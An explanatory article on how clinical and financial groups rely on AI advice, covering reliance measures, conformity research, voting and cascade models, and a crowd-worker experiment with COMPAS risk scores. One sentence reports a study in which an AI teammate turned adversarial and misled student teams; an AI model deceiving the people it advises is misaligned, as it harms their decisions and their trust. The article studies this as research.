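# How clinical and financial teams rely on AI advice when they decide together

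## What group reliance on AI means and how it is measured

Group reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which people who decide together act on the same AI advice. Hospitals and banks leave many of their more important decisions to groups, some of which now receive AI output. Most research on AI advice is about people deciding alone. In a group, each member also sees or guesses what the others think of the advice, which can strengthen or weaken the AI's influence on the final decision.

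A tumour board is a regular meeting in which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists agree on a treatment plan for each cancer patient. Suppose the board's screen shows a patient's record beside an AI recommendation for chemotherapy after surgery. One oncologist has read the file beforehand and leans towards observation alone because the patient is 78 and frail. She now has her own reading of the case, the AI recommendation, and the opinions of her colleagues, two of whom have just nodded at the screen.

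A bank's credit committee would be in much the same position if it decided on a business loan with an AI risk score on a shared dashboard. Each member would have studied the accounts and would see both the score and which colleagues had already marked the loan for approval. Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans* describes a related task, in which a loan officer or credit committee signs off on how the bank accounts for the risk of unpaid loans, because regulators and auditors need to know how the bank reached its estimate.

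In both settings, the three sources are brought together by a shared interface, which is a display, record, chat or dashboard where all members see the same AI output and often one another's reactions. The oncologist therefore gets the AI recommendation directly from the screen and again through colleagues whose opinions it may have shaped. When two colleagues agree, they may have read the file independently, or they may both be repeating what they saw on the screen. If the recommendation is wrong, everyone who relies on it makes an error on the same patient, which is called a correlated error.

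### Trust, reliance and the effect of colleagues

Trust is the belief or attitude that the AI is dependable. Reliance is acting on its advice, and researchers measure it by behaviour, such as how often the final decision matches the advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and warn against using trust as a measure of reliance. People may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or distrust a system they have to use anyway.

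Physicians' opinions of AI advice can differ from how they use it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI output. The radiologists rated the advice labelled as AI output lower in quality, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnostic accuracy. A survey of opinions alone would have suggested that radiologists resist AI advice. Each physician worked alone, so the experiment does not show how a colleague's doubts would have affected the diagnoses.

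Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Colleagues can affect both. Social reinforcement is a rise in reliance that occurs because members see one another accept the AI's advice, as when an oncologist drops her objection after two colleagues nod in agreement with the AI. Diluted trust is a fall in the AI's influence that occurs because the group has other opinions to weigh or because colleagues doubt the AI. For example, a loan officer who would have followed the risk score on his own may set it aside after a colleague recalls a borrower whom the system badly misjudged. Social reinforcement helps when the advice is right and hurts when it is wrong, while diluted trust does the reverse. To detect either effect, researchers have to compare people who see their colleagues' reactions with people who see only the AI's advice.

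### Conformity and automation bias

Psychologists studied how colleagues influence a person's judgment long before AI. In the early 1950s, Solomon Asch asked participants to say aloud which of three lines matched another line in length. People who did this alone rarely erred. In the experiment, everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and on selected trials they all gave the same wrong answer. Many participants gave that answer too at least some of the time, while others never did. When Asch had one of his helpers give the right answer, conformity fell sharply. The experiments became the standard demonstration of majority influence, in which the opinion most group members hold sways the others.

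In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons people conform to a group. Under informational influence, people follow others because they take their opinions as evidence. Under normative influence, they follow others to gain approval or avoid disapproval. A related term, social proof, means treating the fact that others chose an option as a reason to choose it. In Deutsch and Gerard's version of the line task, participants who answered anonymously conformed less than those who answered face to face, but they still conformed. An anonymous vote should therefore help a junior doctor who fears contradicting the head of surgery, but it will do little for one who sincerely thinks that two other people's agreement is strong evidence.

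Informational and normative influence are mixed in real meetings. Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, give the example of an assistant who follows a senior physician and may be deferring to expertise or to power. To separate the two influences, they had 60 lay people play an assistant physician choosing between two diagnoses. Each participant saw one symptom and up to three diagnoses from human or AI "clinicians". Each of these clues had a two-thirds chance of being right, so the probability of each disease can be calculated. If the two diseases are equally likely at first, a symptom and one diagnosis that agree make a disease 80% likely, and a second agreeing diagnosis raises this to 89%. Changes in judgement that follow the evidence count as informational influence, while any extra weight given to human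 advice over equally accurate AI advice counts as normative influence.

That second step is an inference, because nobody in the experiment could approve or disapprove of the participant, and someone who disbelieved the AI's stated accuracy would produce the same pattern. Zhong and colleagues regard the extra weight as an internalised habit that works without open pressure. They also report that earlier experiments with robots and avatars in Asch's line task generally found no normative conformity unless the machines had strong human-like features. So a bare risk score on a dashboard probably works mainly as evidence, and carries social pressure when a respected colleague endorses it.

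Automation bias is the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own search and checking. Research on aircraft cockpits distinguished errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. A tumour board commits an error of commission when it adopts an unsuitable treatment that the AI recommended. It commits an error of omission when nobody mentions a dangerous drug interaction because the screen shows no warning. Such omissions cannot be detected by counting how often the board agrees with the AI.

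Gaube and colleagues suggest how such errors could arise. Physicians usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice. Advice shown from the start can anchor them to one diagnosis and lead them to look for features that fit it. But the physicians in their experiment often followed wrong advice whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human radiologist, so some of what looks like automation bias may be a general readiness to agree with whatever advice comes first.

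### Measures of reliance

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of all cases in which the final decision matches the AI advice. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, add two measures that take account of whether the advice was right:

- Over-reliance = cases in which the final decision matches wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the advice is wrong.
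- Under-reliance = cases in which the final decision differs from correct advice ÷ all cases in which the advice is correct.

For example, a credit committee might decide on 100 loan applications with AI advice that is right on 80 and wrong on 20. The committee follows 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations, so its over-reliance is 8 ÷ 20, or 40%. It rejects 16 of the 80 correct ones, so its under-reliance is 16 ÷ 80, or 20%. It follows the other 64 correct ones, so its agreement rate is (8 + 64) ÷ 100, or 72%. The table compares this committee (A) with two others that agree with the AI more often.

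| Committee | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Agreement | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72% | 20% | 40% | 76 |
| B | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84% | 5% | 40% | 88 |
| C | 64 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 84% | 20% | 100% | 64 |

Although B and C have the same agreement rate, B makes 12 more correct decisions than A, and C makes 12 fewer than A.

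Groups often become more willing to follow both correct and wrong AI advice, because their members cannot tell the two apart. The effect on the group's accuracy then depends on how accurate the AI is. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the group follows both correct and wrong advice *d* percentage points more often, the group's accuracy changes by (2*a* − 1) × *d* points. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, following it 10 points more often raises the group's accuracy by 6 points. With one that is right 57% of the time, the gain is 1.4 points, and below 50% the group becomes less accurate. In the study by Chiang and colleagues, the AI was right on only 56.7% of the groups' cases, which helps explain why groups agreed with it more than individuals did without being significantly more accurate.

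The arithmetic assumes two options. A tumour board usually has more, and a board that rejects a wrong recommendation can still choose another wrong treatment. The agreement rate also depends on how finely researchers divide the options. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (Liu, Wang and He, 2026), a review of AI in tumour boards, describes a comparison for 179 patients with stage II colon cancer. The AI and the board agreed in 70.4% of cases when the researchers counted observation and two kinds of chemotherapy as separate options, and in 91.1% when they combined the two kinds of chemotherapy.

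A committee that would have refused a loan anyway will match an AI recommendation to refuse it, so matching the advice does not prove reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore uses a stricter definition, under which a person over-relies only when she first decides correctly, then sees wrong advice and switches to it. Suppose the advice is wrong in 20 cases. In 10 of them, she had already made the same mistake and keeps to it. In the other 10, she was right at first but switches in 4. Her final decision matches the wrong advice in 14 of the 20 cases, which is 70% over-reliance by the simple formula. By the stricter definition, she over-relied in 4 of the 10 cases she first got right. The other 10 are left out because the outcome cannot show reliance when the first decision and the advice already agree.

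For estimates on a scale, such as a probability of default, researchers use the weight of advice. The measure comes from experiments on human advice in which a "judge" hears an "advisor" and then decides, a set-up that, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), researchers later carried over to AI:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

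A loan officer estimates the risk of default at 4%, sees an AI score of 10%, and settles on 7%. His weight of advice is (7 − 4) ÷ (10 − 4) = 0.5, which means he moved halfway to the AI's score. As *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) explains, zero means no revision and one means full adoption, but values below zero and above one can occur, and the ratio is unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the score had been 4.2% and the officer's final figure 5%, the weight would have been 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, though he moved by only one percentage point. The mean weight also depends on whether people who changed nothing are counted. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment in which individuals chose pension portfolios, it was 0.51 among those who revised their choice and 0.41 with the other 77 included.

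Weight of advice is harder to interpret in a group. If a colleague had independently put the risk at 7%, the officer's move from 4% to 7% could equally mean that he went halfway to the AI's estimate or all the way to his colleague's. Researchers can tell these apart only if they record each member's private estimate and control who sees what, and when. Most experiments do record a first decision, and Raees and Papangelis count 20 of 22 that asked for one before showing the advice. When a screen shows the AI recommendation beside the patient record from the start, no first decision is recorded, so researchers who want these measures from a real tumour board would have to change how the board works.

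### Kinds of study

The word "team" in a paper's title does not reliably show whom the researchers tested. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), Shi, Wang and colleagues read 86 papers on people working with AI and found 27 about one person with one AI and 23 about several people working as peers. Fourteen of the 27 one-person papers still used terms such as teamwork or coordination for their outcomes. Shi and colleagues picked the papers for variety, so these counts do not show how common each kind of study is in the whole field.

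Experiments in which one person uses an AI can measure reliance and automation bias precisely, and they can include real experts. In one that Shi and colleagues discuss, endoscopists judged videos of lesions with and without AI support. These experiments don't directly measure how colleagues influence each other. Other researchers, such as Zhong and colleagues, show one person the opinions of several advisers. They control every opinion, so they can isolate the effect of a majority or a dissenter, but the advisers are invented and don't respond to the participant's arguments.

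Experiments with whole groups let researchers observe how members discuss a decision and how a consensus rule, such as majority vote or unanimity, turns their opinions into one decision. These groups often consist of strangers who meet once and have no rank or shared history. Simulations with professionals are closer to practice. In another paper in the audit, physicians and nurses worked in four-person intensive-care teams with an AI agent. Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions, but they need to be tested against behaviour. They include models of information cascades, in which people copy earlier choices instead of using their own information.

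Many clinical studies compare AI output with the decisions of real tumour boards. In *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy*, the AI recommendation matched the board's decision in 76% of 101 cases, and every patient received the treatment the board had chosen. This figure measures agreement rather than reliance, because measuring reliance would require the board to have the AI's advice when it decided. It also doesn't measure correctness, since boards differ from one another and make mistakes, as Liu and colleagues point out.

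Most of the experimental evidence comes from lay people. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, mostly crowd workers recruited online, and 7 of the 22 used a simulated AI. Specialists may catch errors that novices miss, but they also work within hierarchies and face liability, which online tasks leave out, so it is unclear whether these results overstate or understate how much specialists rely on AI.

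Few researchers have observed real teams using AI advice. *Discrepancies Between MDT Recommendations and AI-Generated Decisions in Gynecologic Oncology* is a retrospective comparison, and it calls for studies inside live board meetings to see how clinicians interpret AI output and work it into a joint decision. Even studies of people working with AI often omit who could see the AI output, which is the detail that matters most for a shared interface. Only 20 of the 86 papers in the audit by Shi and colleagues specified this.

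## What models of group decision predict when everyone sees the same AI advice

Most predictions about a shared interface come from general models of how groups decide. Four apply here, and each is either much older than today's AI systems or uses only simple arithmetic. In the first, members vote. In the second, they choose one after another. In the third, they repeatedly average their estimates, and in the fourth, every opinion gets the same weight. A committee of three is enough to illustrate each model.

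### Majority voting

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet explained why a group can decide better than its members. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) gives the modern form of his theorem, which concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then the majority's chance of being right increases with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

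Suppose each of three members of a credit committee independently judges 70% of loans correctly. All three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of loans, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right on 78.4%. The committee does better than its members because when one member misjudges a loan, the other two often judge it correctly.

The same sum applies to reliance. If each member independently follows the AI on a given case with probability *p*, all three follow it with probability *p*³ and exactly two with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Adding these gives the probability that the majority follows the AI:

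3*p*² − 2*p*³

If each of three members follows the AI with probability 50%, the majority also follows it with probability 50%. An individual probability of 60% gives a majority probability of 65%, and 80% gives 90%. Below 50%, voting lowers the probability, so 40% becomes 35%. Voting alone therefore amplifies any tendency above 50%, by at most about 10 percentage points with three members. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes the curve relating individual to majority probability for any odd number of voters from three upwards. The curve is convex below 50% and concave above it.

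This increase comes from counting votes, not from social reinforcement. Three people voting in separate rooms, unable to see one another's reactions, could still produce it. A researcher who finds that groups follow the AI more often than individuals do may have found only this effect.

Voting can reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. If members follow correct advice 80% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time, the majority follows correct advice 90% of the time and wrong advice 35% of the time. But voting increases over-reliance when members follow wrong advice more than half the time.

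The formula applies to each case separately, so an average across cases can mislead. Suppose each member follows the AI with probability 90% on half of the cases and 30% on the rest. The members' average is 60%, but the majority follows the AI on 97% of the first half and 22% of the second, which averages 59%. The overall figure shows no amplification, even though the committee is more consistent than its individual members on each kind of case.

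How often a committee follows the AI also depends on its voting rule. If each of three members independently follows the AI with probability 70%, the committee adopts the AI's recommendation in 34% of cases when adoption requires a unanimous vote, and in 97% when rejection does.

### Correlated error from a shared AI

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters' errors are independent, and a secret ballot does not guarantee that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence. For example, three loan officers who read the same wrong risk score could all make the same mistake even if they vote secretly.

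Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989) introduced models of dependence between voters in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*. In one, which later researchers call the opinion-leader model, a non-voting leader forms a judgement, and each voter copies it with a fixed probability and otherwise uses their own. An AI recommendation on a shared screen can serve as the leader's judgement.

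Let each member of the credit committee copy the AI half the time and otherwise judge the loan alone, with 70% accuracy. The equations in Karge (2026), *Bridging Dependence*, then give the error rates:

- When the AI is wrong, a member errs by copying it (50%) or by making an independent mistake (half of 30%), for a total of 65%. The majority errs in about 72% of these cases.
- When the AI is right, a member errs only by making an independent mistake, which happens 15% of the time. The majority errs in about 6% of these cases.

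Voting therefore corrects individual members' mistakes when the AI is right, but reinforces the mistake they share when the AI is wrong. The table shows how this changes with committee size if the AI, like each member, is right on 70% of loans.

| Members | Majority right without AI | Majority wrong when AI is right | Majority wrong when AI is wrong | Majority right overall with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
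| 1 | 70% | 15% | 65% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 6% | 72% | 74% |
| 5 | 84% | 3% | 76% | 75% |
| 9 | 90% | 1% | 83% | 75% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 100% | 70% |

With the AI, accuracy peaks at five members and then slowly falls towards the AI's own accuracy, because a very large committee reproduces the AI's answers. Kaniovski (2008) modelled correlation differently and found that enlarging a jury with positively correlated votes can lower its accuracy up to a certain size and raise it beyond that. The best committee size therefore depends on how members' errors come to be correlated.

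An AI can also make each member of a committee more accurate while making the committee less accurate. In a committee of three that decides by majority vote, each member might be right on 70% of loans without the AI. If the AI is right on 75% of loans and each member copies it half the time, each member's accuracy rises to 72.5%, but the majority's falls from 78.4% to 77.5% because the members share more of their errors. In this example, the committee gains only if the AI is right on more than about 76% of loans. A bank that tested the AI on individual loan officers could miss the drop in the committee's accuracy.

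Whether a large group can overcome an AI's mistakes depends on how often its members copy the AI. Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024) prove in *To Lead or to be Led* that it can if the rate of copying stays below Δ*p* ÷ (Δ*p* + 1). Here Δ*p* is how much more likely members are, on average and judging alone, to choose the right option than any wrong one. For members who are right 70% of the time and wrong 30%, Δ*p* is 0.4 and the limit is 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 29%. If they copy the AI 20% of the time, a three-member group deciding by majority vote errs in 41% of the cases where the AI is wrong, and adding members reduces this share.

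The correlation between two members' votes measures their loss of independence. Karge shows that when members and leader are equally accurate, this correlation is the square of the copying rate, so copying half the time gives a correlation of 0.25. According to a formula in *Odds Law* (2026), the vote share from *n* votes with correlation γ is as stable as the share from *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.25, three members' vote share is as stable as that of two independent members, and even a very large committee's is no more stable than that of four.

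A unanimous vote becomes weaker evidence as well. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that unanimity looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong, and that correlated errors can make unanimous error more common. They study panels of AI advisers, but the calculation also works for people. Three independent members who are each right 70% of the time agree on 37% of loans and are right in 93% of those cases. If each member copies the same equally accurate AI half the time, they agree on 53% of loans but are right in only 84% of those cases.

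A second AI system would help only to the extent that its errors differed from the first one's. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* considers AI agents that are each right 80% of the time. With the error correlations measured between openly available models from different families, even a majority vote among infinitely many agents would still have between 21% and 90% of a single agent's error.

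The opinion-leader model assumes that people copy the AI at random, regardless of how difficult the case is. Specialists may instead copy it mainly when they are unsure and reject it when it contradicts something obvious, which would reduce the harm from wrong advice. The model also leaves out discussion. When an oncologist tells a tumour board how frail a patient is, she gives her colleagues information the AI may have lacked, which can change their chance of being right before they vote.

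### Cascades and double counting

Members of a real committee often hear one another before they decide. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) and Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) both modelled people who choose in turn and see the earlier choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues define an informational cascade as a situation in which a person does best to follow the earlier choices, whatever her own information suggests.

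Suppose a tumour board without AI is choosing between two treatments. Each specialist has a private reading of the case that is right two times in three, which gives odds of 2:1. The surgeon states his reading first, and the radiologist's agrees. The oncologist's reading favours the other treatment. Her colleagues' two readings together give odds of 4:1, and her own reduces these to 2:1, still in favour of their choice. If she cares only about being right, she follows them. The fourth specialist learns nothing from her statement, because she would have said the same whatever her own reading was. He therefore faces the same 4:1 odds and also follows. When the first two speakers agree, they are wrong one time in five, and the rest of the board then makes the same error.

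An AI recommendation on the screen can start a cascade before anyone speaks. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time. Even the first specialist should follow it against his own reading, because it is more reliable than his reading, and so should everyone after him. The board will then be right 80% of the time however many specialists attend, because none of their readings affects the decision. If three specialists wrote down their readings first, the best rule would be to overrule the AI only when all three opposed it, and the board would be right 83% of the time. With five specialists, the best rule for combining their readings with the AI's advice would make the board right 86% of the time. The cascade is inefficient in Banerjee's sense, because each person chooses sensibly but the group doesn't use what its members know.

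Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in a laboratory experiment published in 1997. Participants guessed in turn which of two urns the experimenters had chosen. Each participant heard the earlier guesses and privately saw one ball drawn from the chosen urn. The ball's colour indicated the right urn two times in three. Cascades formed in most rounds where the draws made them possible, and some led participants to the wrong urn. Later researchers, including Zhong and colleagues, adapted this design to medical diagnosis.

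Cascades are also fragile, in that a little new public information can overturn settled behaviour, which Bikhchandani and colleagues wanted to explain. If the tumour board learned that the AI was right on only 60% of frail patients, the odds that its advice was correct would fall from 4:1 to 3:2. A specialist's own 2:1 reading would then outweigh the advice, so the first specialist whose reading differed from it would disagree openly. This is one way a colleague's warning can produce diluted trust.

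People in a cascade reason correctly and know that those who merely follow others add no evidence. Double counting occurs when someone treats the followers' agreement as new evidence. Suppose an AI recommendation is right two times in three and two colleagues repeat it without checking. The true odds that it is right are still 2:1, or 67%. An oncologist who treats all three opinions as independent multiplies 2 × 2 × 2 and gets 8:1, or 89%. If her own equally reliable reading points the other way, the true odds are even, but she will think the AI's choice is 80% likely to be right.

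Zhong and colleagues could multiply the odds in this way because they told participants that each clinician had received independent information about the patient. The opinion-leader model shows how much a colleague's agreement supports the AI's advice when he has already seen it. Suppose he copies the AI half the time and otherwise gives his own reading, which is right two times in three. He then agrees with the AI in 83% of the cases where it is right and 67% of those where it is wrong. His agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the AI is right by only 1.25, where an independent reading would double them. If two such colleagues agree with the AI, the odds rise from 2:1 to about 3:1, or a 76% chance that it is right, compared with the 89% that double counting would give.

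His disagreement, however, is as informative as an independent reader's, because copying the AI never produces an objection. He contradicts the AI in 17% of the cases where it is right and in 33% of those where it is wrong, so his objection halves the odds that it is right. A board that knows its members all saw the same AI advice should therefore learn more from one objection than from one agreement.

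People may not distinguish correlated signals from independent ones. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent and had trouble with potentially misleading evidence. People who make this mistake would count the same evidence more than once, so seeing others agree would reinforce their views even when nobody felt pressure to conform.

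In the cascade model, people see each other's choices but not the reasons for them. In a meeting, an oncologist can ask a surgeon whether he noticed something in the scan or is relying on the AI's advice, and his answer could stop a cascade. The model also leaves out normative influence, because it assumes that people want only to be right.

### Repeated averaging

Credit committees often have to agree on a number, such as a probability of default. In Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, each member repeatedly replaces their estimate with a weighted average of everyone's current estimates. Each member's weights add up to one and express how much influence that member gives to the others. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) traces the network theories now used to study human-AI teams back to this model and to a 1990 model by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen.

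An AI score can enter the model as a group member whose estimate never changes. Suppose three loan officers estimate the risk of default at 2%, 4% and 6%, and the AI score is 10%. In each round, every officer gives a weight of 0.4 to their own estimate, 0.2 to each colleague's estimate, and 0.2 to the AI score.

| Round | Officer A | Officer B | Officer C | Officers' mean | Distance from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
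| Start | 2.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 6.0 points |
| 1 | 4.8% | 5.2% | 5.6% | 5.2% | 4.8 points |
| 2 | 6.1% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 3.8 points |
| 3 | 6.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 3.1 points |

The gap between the officers' mean estimate and the AI score shrinks by 20% in each round. About half of the gap (0.8³) remains after three rounds, and with enough rounds the officers reach the AI's 10%. Without the AI, they would have settled on 4%. Their estimates are within 0.2 points of each other after two rounds, long before they match the AI score, so the committee might take its agreement as a sign that it has found the right answer while its estimate is still moving.

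In the model, even an officer who gives the AI no weight will eventually reach its score if she listens to colleagues who give it some. She follows them as they move towards the score, and nothing pulls her back. This extreme form of social reinforcement happens just as surely when the score is wrong.

In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, each person combines the group's influence with his or her own first opinion in every round. If the loan officers give half the weight to their first estimates and half to the weighted average above, they still disagree at the end, settling at about 3.9%, 5.0% and 6.1%. Their mean has moved from 4% to 5%, one-sixth of the way to the AI's estimate.

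In this model, the AI's effect depends on when people form their first opinions. An officer who studies the accounts before seeing the score is anchored to an estimate she made independently. If she sees the score first, holding on to her estimate may preserve the AI's influence.

Both models suit estimates better than choices between treatments, since a tumour board cannot average surgery and observation. They also keep the weights fixed, whereas a committee that had just seen the AI misjudge a large borrower would probably give it less weight in the next case. A member with a strong argument would also gain influence that these equations do not include.

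### Equal weighting

The simplest model of diluted trust gives each user and the AI the same weight, so the AI counts for one half of the final estimate with one user, one third with two, and one quarter with three. If a single loan officer thinks the risk of default is 4% and the AI score is 10%, equal weighting gives 7%. Three officers whose estimates average 4% would arrive at 5.5% with the same AI score.

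If two officers and an AI each have one vote, the AI's vote decides every case on which the officers disagree. Two officers who judge independently and are each right 70% of the time disagree on 42% of loans, so the AI would settle that share of decisions despite having only one vote in three.

Whether dilution helps depends on how accurate the AI is. When errors are independent, the best weight for a vote is proportional to the logarithm of the odds that it is right. An AI that is right 90% of the time should therefore get about 2.6 times the weight of an officer who is right 70% of the time. With these weights, three officers could overrule the AI if they all disagreed with it, but two could not if the third sided with the AI. Equal weighting would make such a committee reject too much good advice. If the AI were only as accurate as an officer, equal weights would be correct.

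Musaffar and colleagues used equal weighting as a benchmark in a study of 25 teams of three university students. The teams answered trivia questions with an AI that became adversarial in the later rounds. After discussing each question, the students divided influence points among themselves and the AI. Equal weighting predicted how they divided the points more accurately than a model in which people adjusted their trust to each teammate's record of right and wrong answers. A model trained on data from the teams was more accurate than both. Equal weighting therefore misses some of what people do, but a model based only on teammates' records may describe people's behavior even less well. The students had no professional ranks, unlike the members of most hospital and bank committees.

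Dilution also requires that colleagues form their opinions without the AI. Suppose each of the three loan officers has moved halfway to the AI score before the meeting, so that half of each officer's estimate comes from the AI. If the committee then gives equal weight to the three officers and the AI, the AI's total influence is ¼ + (¾ × ½), or 62.5%. Its influence would be only 50% with a single user who weighted it equally with his own independent estimate. The minutes would show one AI score among four opinions, and the committee could believe that it had kept the AI in a minor role.

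### Telling the predictions apart

The models disagree about whether a group will rely on AI more than an individual does, but each gives conditions that researchers can check.

| Model | The AI gains influence when | The AI loses influence when | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Each member is more likely than not to follow it on that case | Each member is more likely than not to reject it | The change appears even if members cannot see one another |
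| Cascade | The AI and earlier speakers outweigh a member's own information | Members give their own readings first or learn of a fault in the AI | The result depends on who speaks first |
| DeGroot | Members keep averaging while the AI score stays fixed | No member gives it any weight | Estimates move closer to the AI in every round |
| Friedkin and Johnsen | Members are weakly attached to their first opinions | Members hold on to opinions formed without the AI | Movement stops while members still disagree |
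| Equal weighting | Colleagues' opinions already contain its advice | Colleagues' opinions are independent | Influence falls as independent members join |

Several of these processes can occur in the same meeting. A researcher could separate the effect of voting from that of social reinforcement by comparing people who decide alone, the pooled votes of people who decided alone, and groups whose members see one another's reactions. Suppose individuals follow the AI's advice in 60% of cases, their pooled votes match it in 65%, and the interacting groups follow it in 75%. Voting would then account for 5 of the 15 percentage points between individuals and interacting groups, and the other 10 would come from members seeing one another's reactions.

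## Experiments in which groups decide together with AI

Testing whether people rely on AI more in a group than alone requires giving individuals and groups the same cases with the same advice. Chiang and colleagues did this in 2023 with a criminal justice task. Participants read a defendant's profile and predicted whether that person would reoffend within two years. The profile appeared beside a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool that several American states have used.

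### Groups and individuals with the same risk score

The 326 participants were crowd workers in the United States with little knowledge of the field. Of these, 93 worked alone and 233 worked in 92 groups. The researchers aimed for groups of three, but some members dropped out or stopped responding, which left 49 groups of three and 43 of two.

Everyone first practised alone on eight profiles and learned after each one whether the defendant had reoffended. COMPAS was right on five of the eight, about as often as the participants, so they had seen it make mistakes. Each individual or group then judged six more defendants without feedback. Group members knew one another only by animal avatars and discussed each case in a chatroom. They all had to choose the same answer before moving on to the next case. Participants earned 40 cents for each correct final prediction.

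Groups' decisions matched the AI's prediction in 73% of cases, compared with 60% for individuals. Groups followed more of the correct advice, so their under-reliance was lower (24% against 37%), but they also followed more of the wrong advice, so their over-reliance was higher (68% against 53%). All three differences were statistically significant. Groups made the right decision in 57.8% of cases and individuals in 55.3%, but this difference was not significant.

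Some of this agreement would have occurred without the AI. In a pilot where people did not see its predictions, they were right about only 47.5% of the same defendants, and their predictions matched those of COMPAS 42.3% of the time. Seeing the AI's prediction therefore raised agreement by about 18 percentage points among individuals and 31 points among groups. Based on the pilot averages, people without the AI would have matched about 41% of its correct predictions and 44% of its wrong ones, so their own judgement barely helped them tell good advice from bad. Talking to others did not help them do so either. Groups followed correct advice 8 points more often than wrong advice, compared with 10 points for individuals.

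The assignment to groups was not entirely random. Twenty-two of the 93 individuals had waited for a group that never formed and then worked alone, and the software removed group members who stopped responding. The groups may therefore have contained more attentive people. On the practice cases, though, individuals and group members did not differ significantly in accuracy or reliance.

Participants also rated their confidence in each final decision from 1 to 5. Individuals were much less confident when they went against the AI, but group members showed no similar drop. Confidence differed significantly between group members and individuals only when they correctly rejected wrong advice. Group members then averaged 4.09 and individuals 3.81, a difference that only just reached significance. Colleagues' agreement may have made up for the lack of support from the AI.

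After learning the outcomes, participants divided the credit or blame for each decision among themselves, the AI and any teammates. Chiang and colleagues adjusted the answers so that 1 meant an equal share. For correct decisions, group members gave the AI more credit than individuals did (0.96 against 0.89) and took less themselves (1.01 against 1.10). For wrong decisions, groups and individuals did not differ significantly in how they assigned blame, so the experiment provides no evidence that groups blame the AI more readily.

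The gap in accuracy between Black and white defendants was smaller for groups than for individuals, even though groups relied more heavily on COMPAS, which is biased. Among the defendants in the experiment who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly predicted that 44% of the Black defendants and 11% of the white defendants would. Individuals were right about 48.4% of Black defendants, 14 points below their accuracy for white defendants, while groups were right about 56.9% of Black defendants and 58.7% of white defendants. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly on the two other main measures of fairness.

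In the recruitment phase, Chiang and colleagues measured how much each person's predictions depended on a defendant's race and on the seriousness of the charge. They called a group diverse if every two members leaned in opposite directions on at least one of these. The 13 diverse groups matched the AI in 60% of cases and the other 79 groups in 75%, but the diverse groups were not reliably more accurate. Chiang and colleagues warn against reading much into so few groups. Group size may also have affected the comparison. Groups of two were probably overrepresented among the 13, because only one pair of members had to differ, compared with three pairs in a group of three.

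### How the AI entered the discussion

The chat logs show that the AI's prediction affected the groups in several ways. Many discussions began with it. One group's first message was "I agree with the machine prediction", and another member opened by saying that a case could go either way and that the machine predicted a new offence. Anyone still undecided then had both the prediction and a colleague's endorsement of it to consider.

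Other participants formed a view from the profile and cited the AI in support. One argued that a woman would not reoffend because she had stayed out of trouble for 42 years, and added that the machine agreed. Used this way, the AI's prediction strengthens whichever view it matches. Some members reposted the prediction during the discussion, although it already stood at the top of the chat. Chiang and colleagues suggest that others may have seen these members as defending the AI's authority and felt pressure to agree, which would be normative influence.

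Groups also used the AI's advice to break ties, a use that doesn't arise when someone decides alone. In one discussion, a participant was unsure but thought that a man who had stolen a car might reoffend, and another said that he would not. A third then wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine", and the first agreed to go along with the others.

Using the AI as a tiebreaker could do more harm than the number of ties suggests, because people tend to disagree about difficult cases, and the AI may also err more often on those. For example, a credit committee that cannot agree on a borrower with an unusual business might defer to a risk score based on very few similar borrowers.

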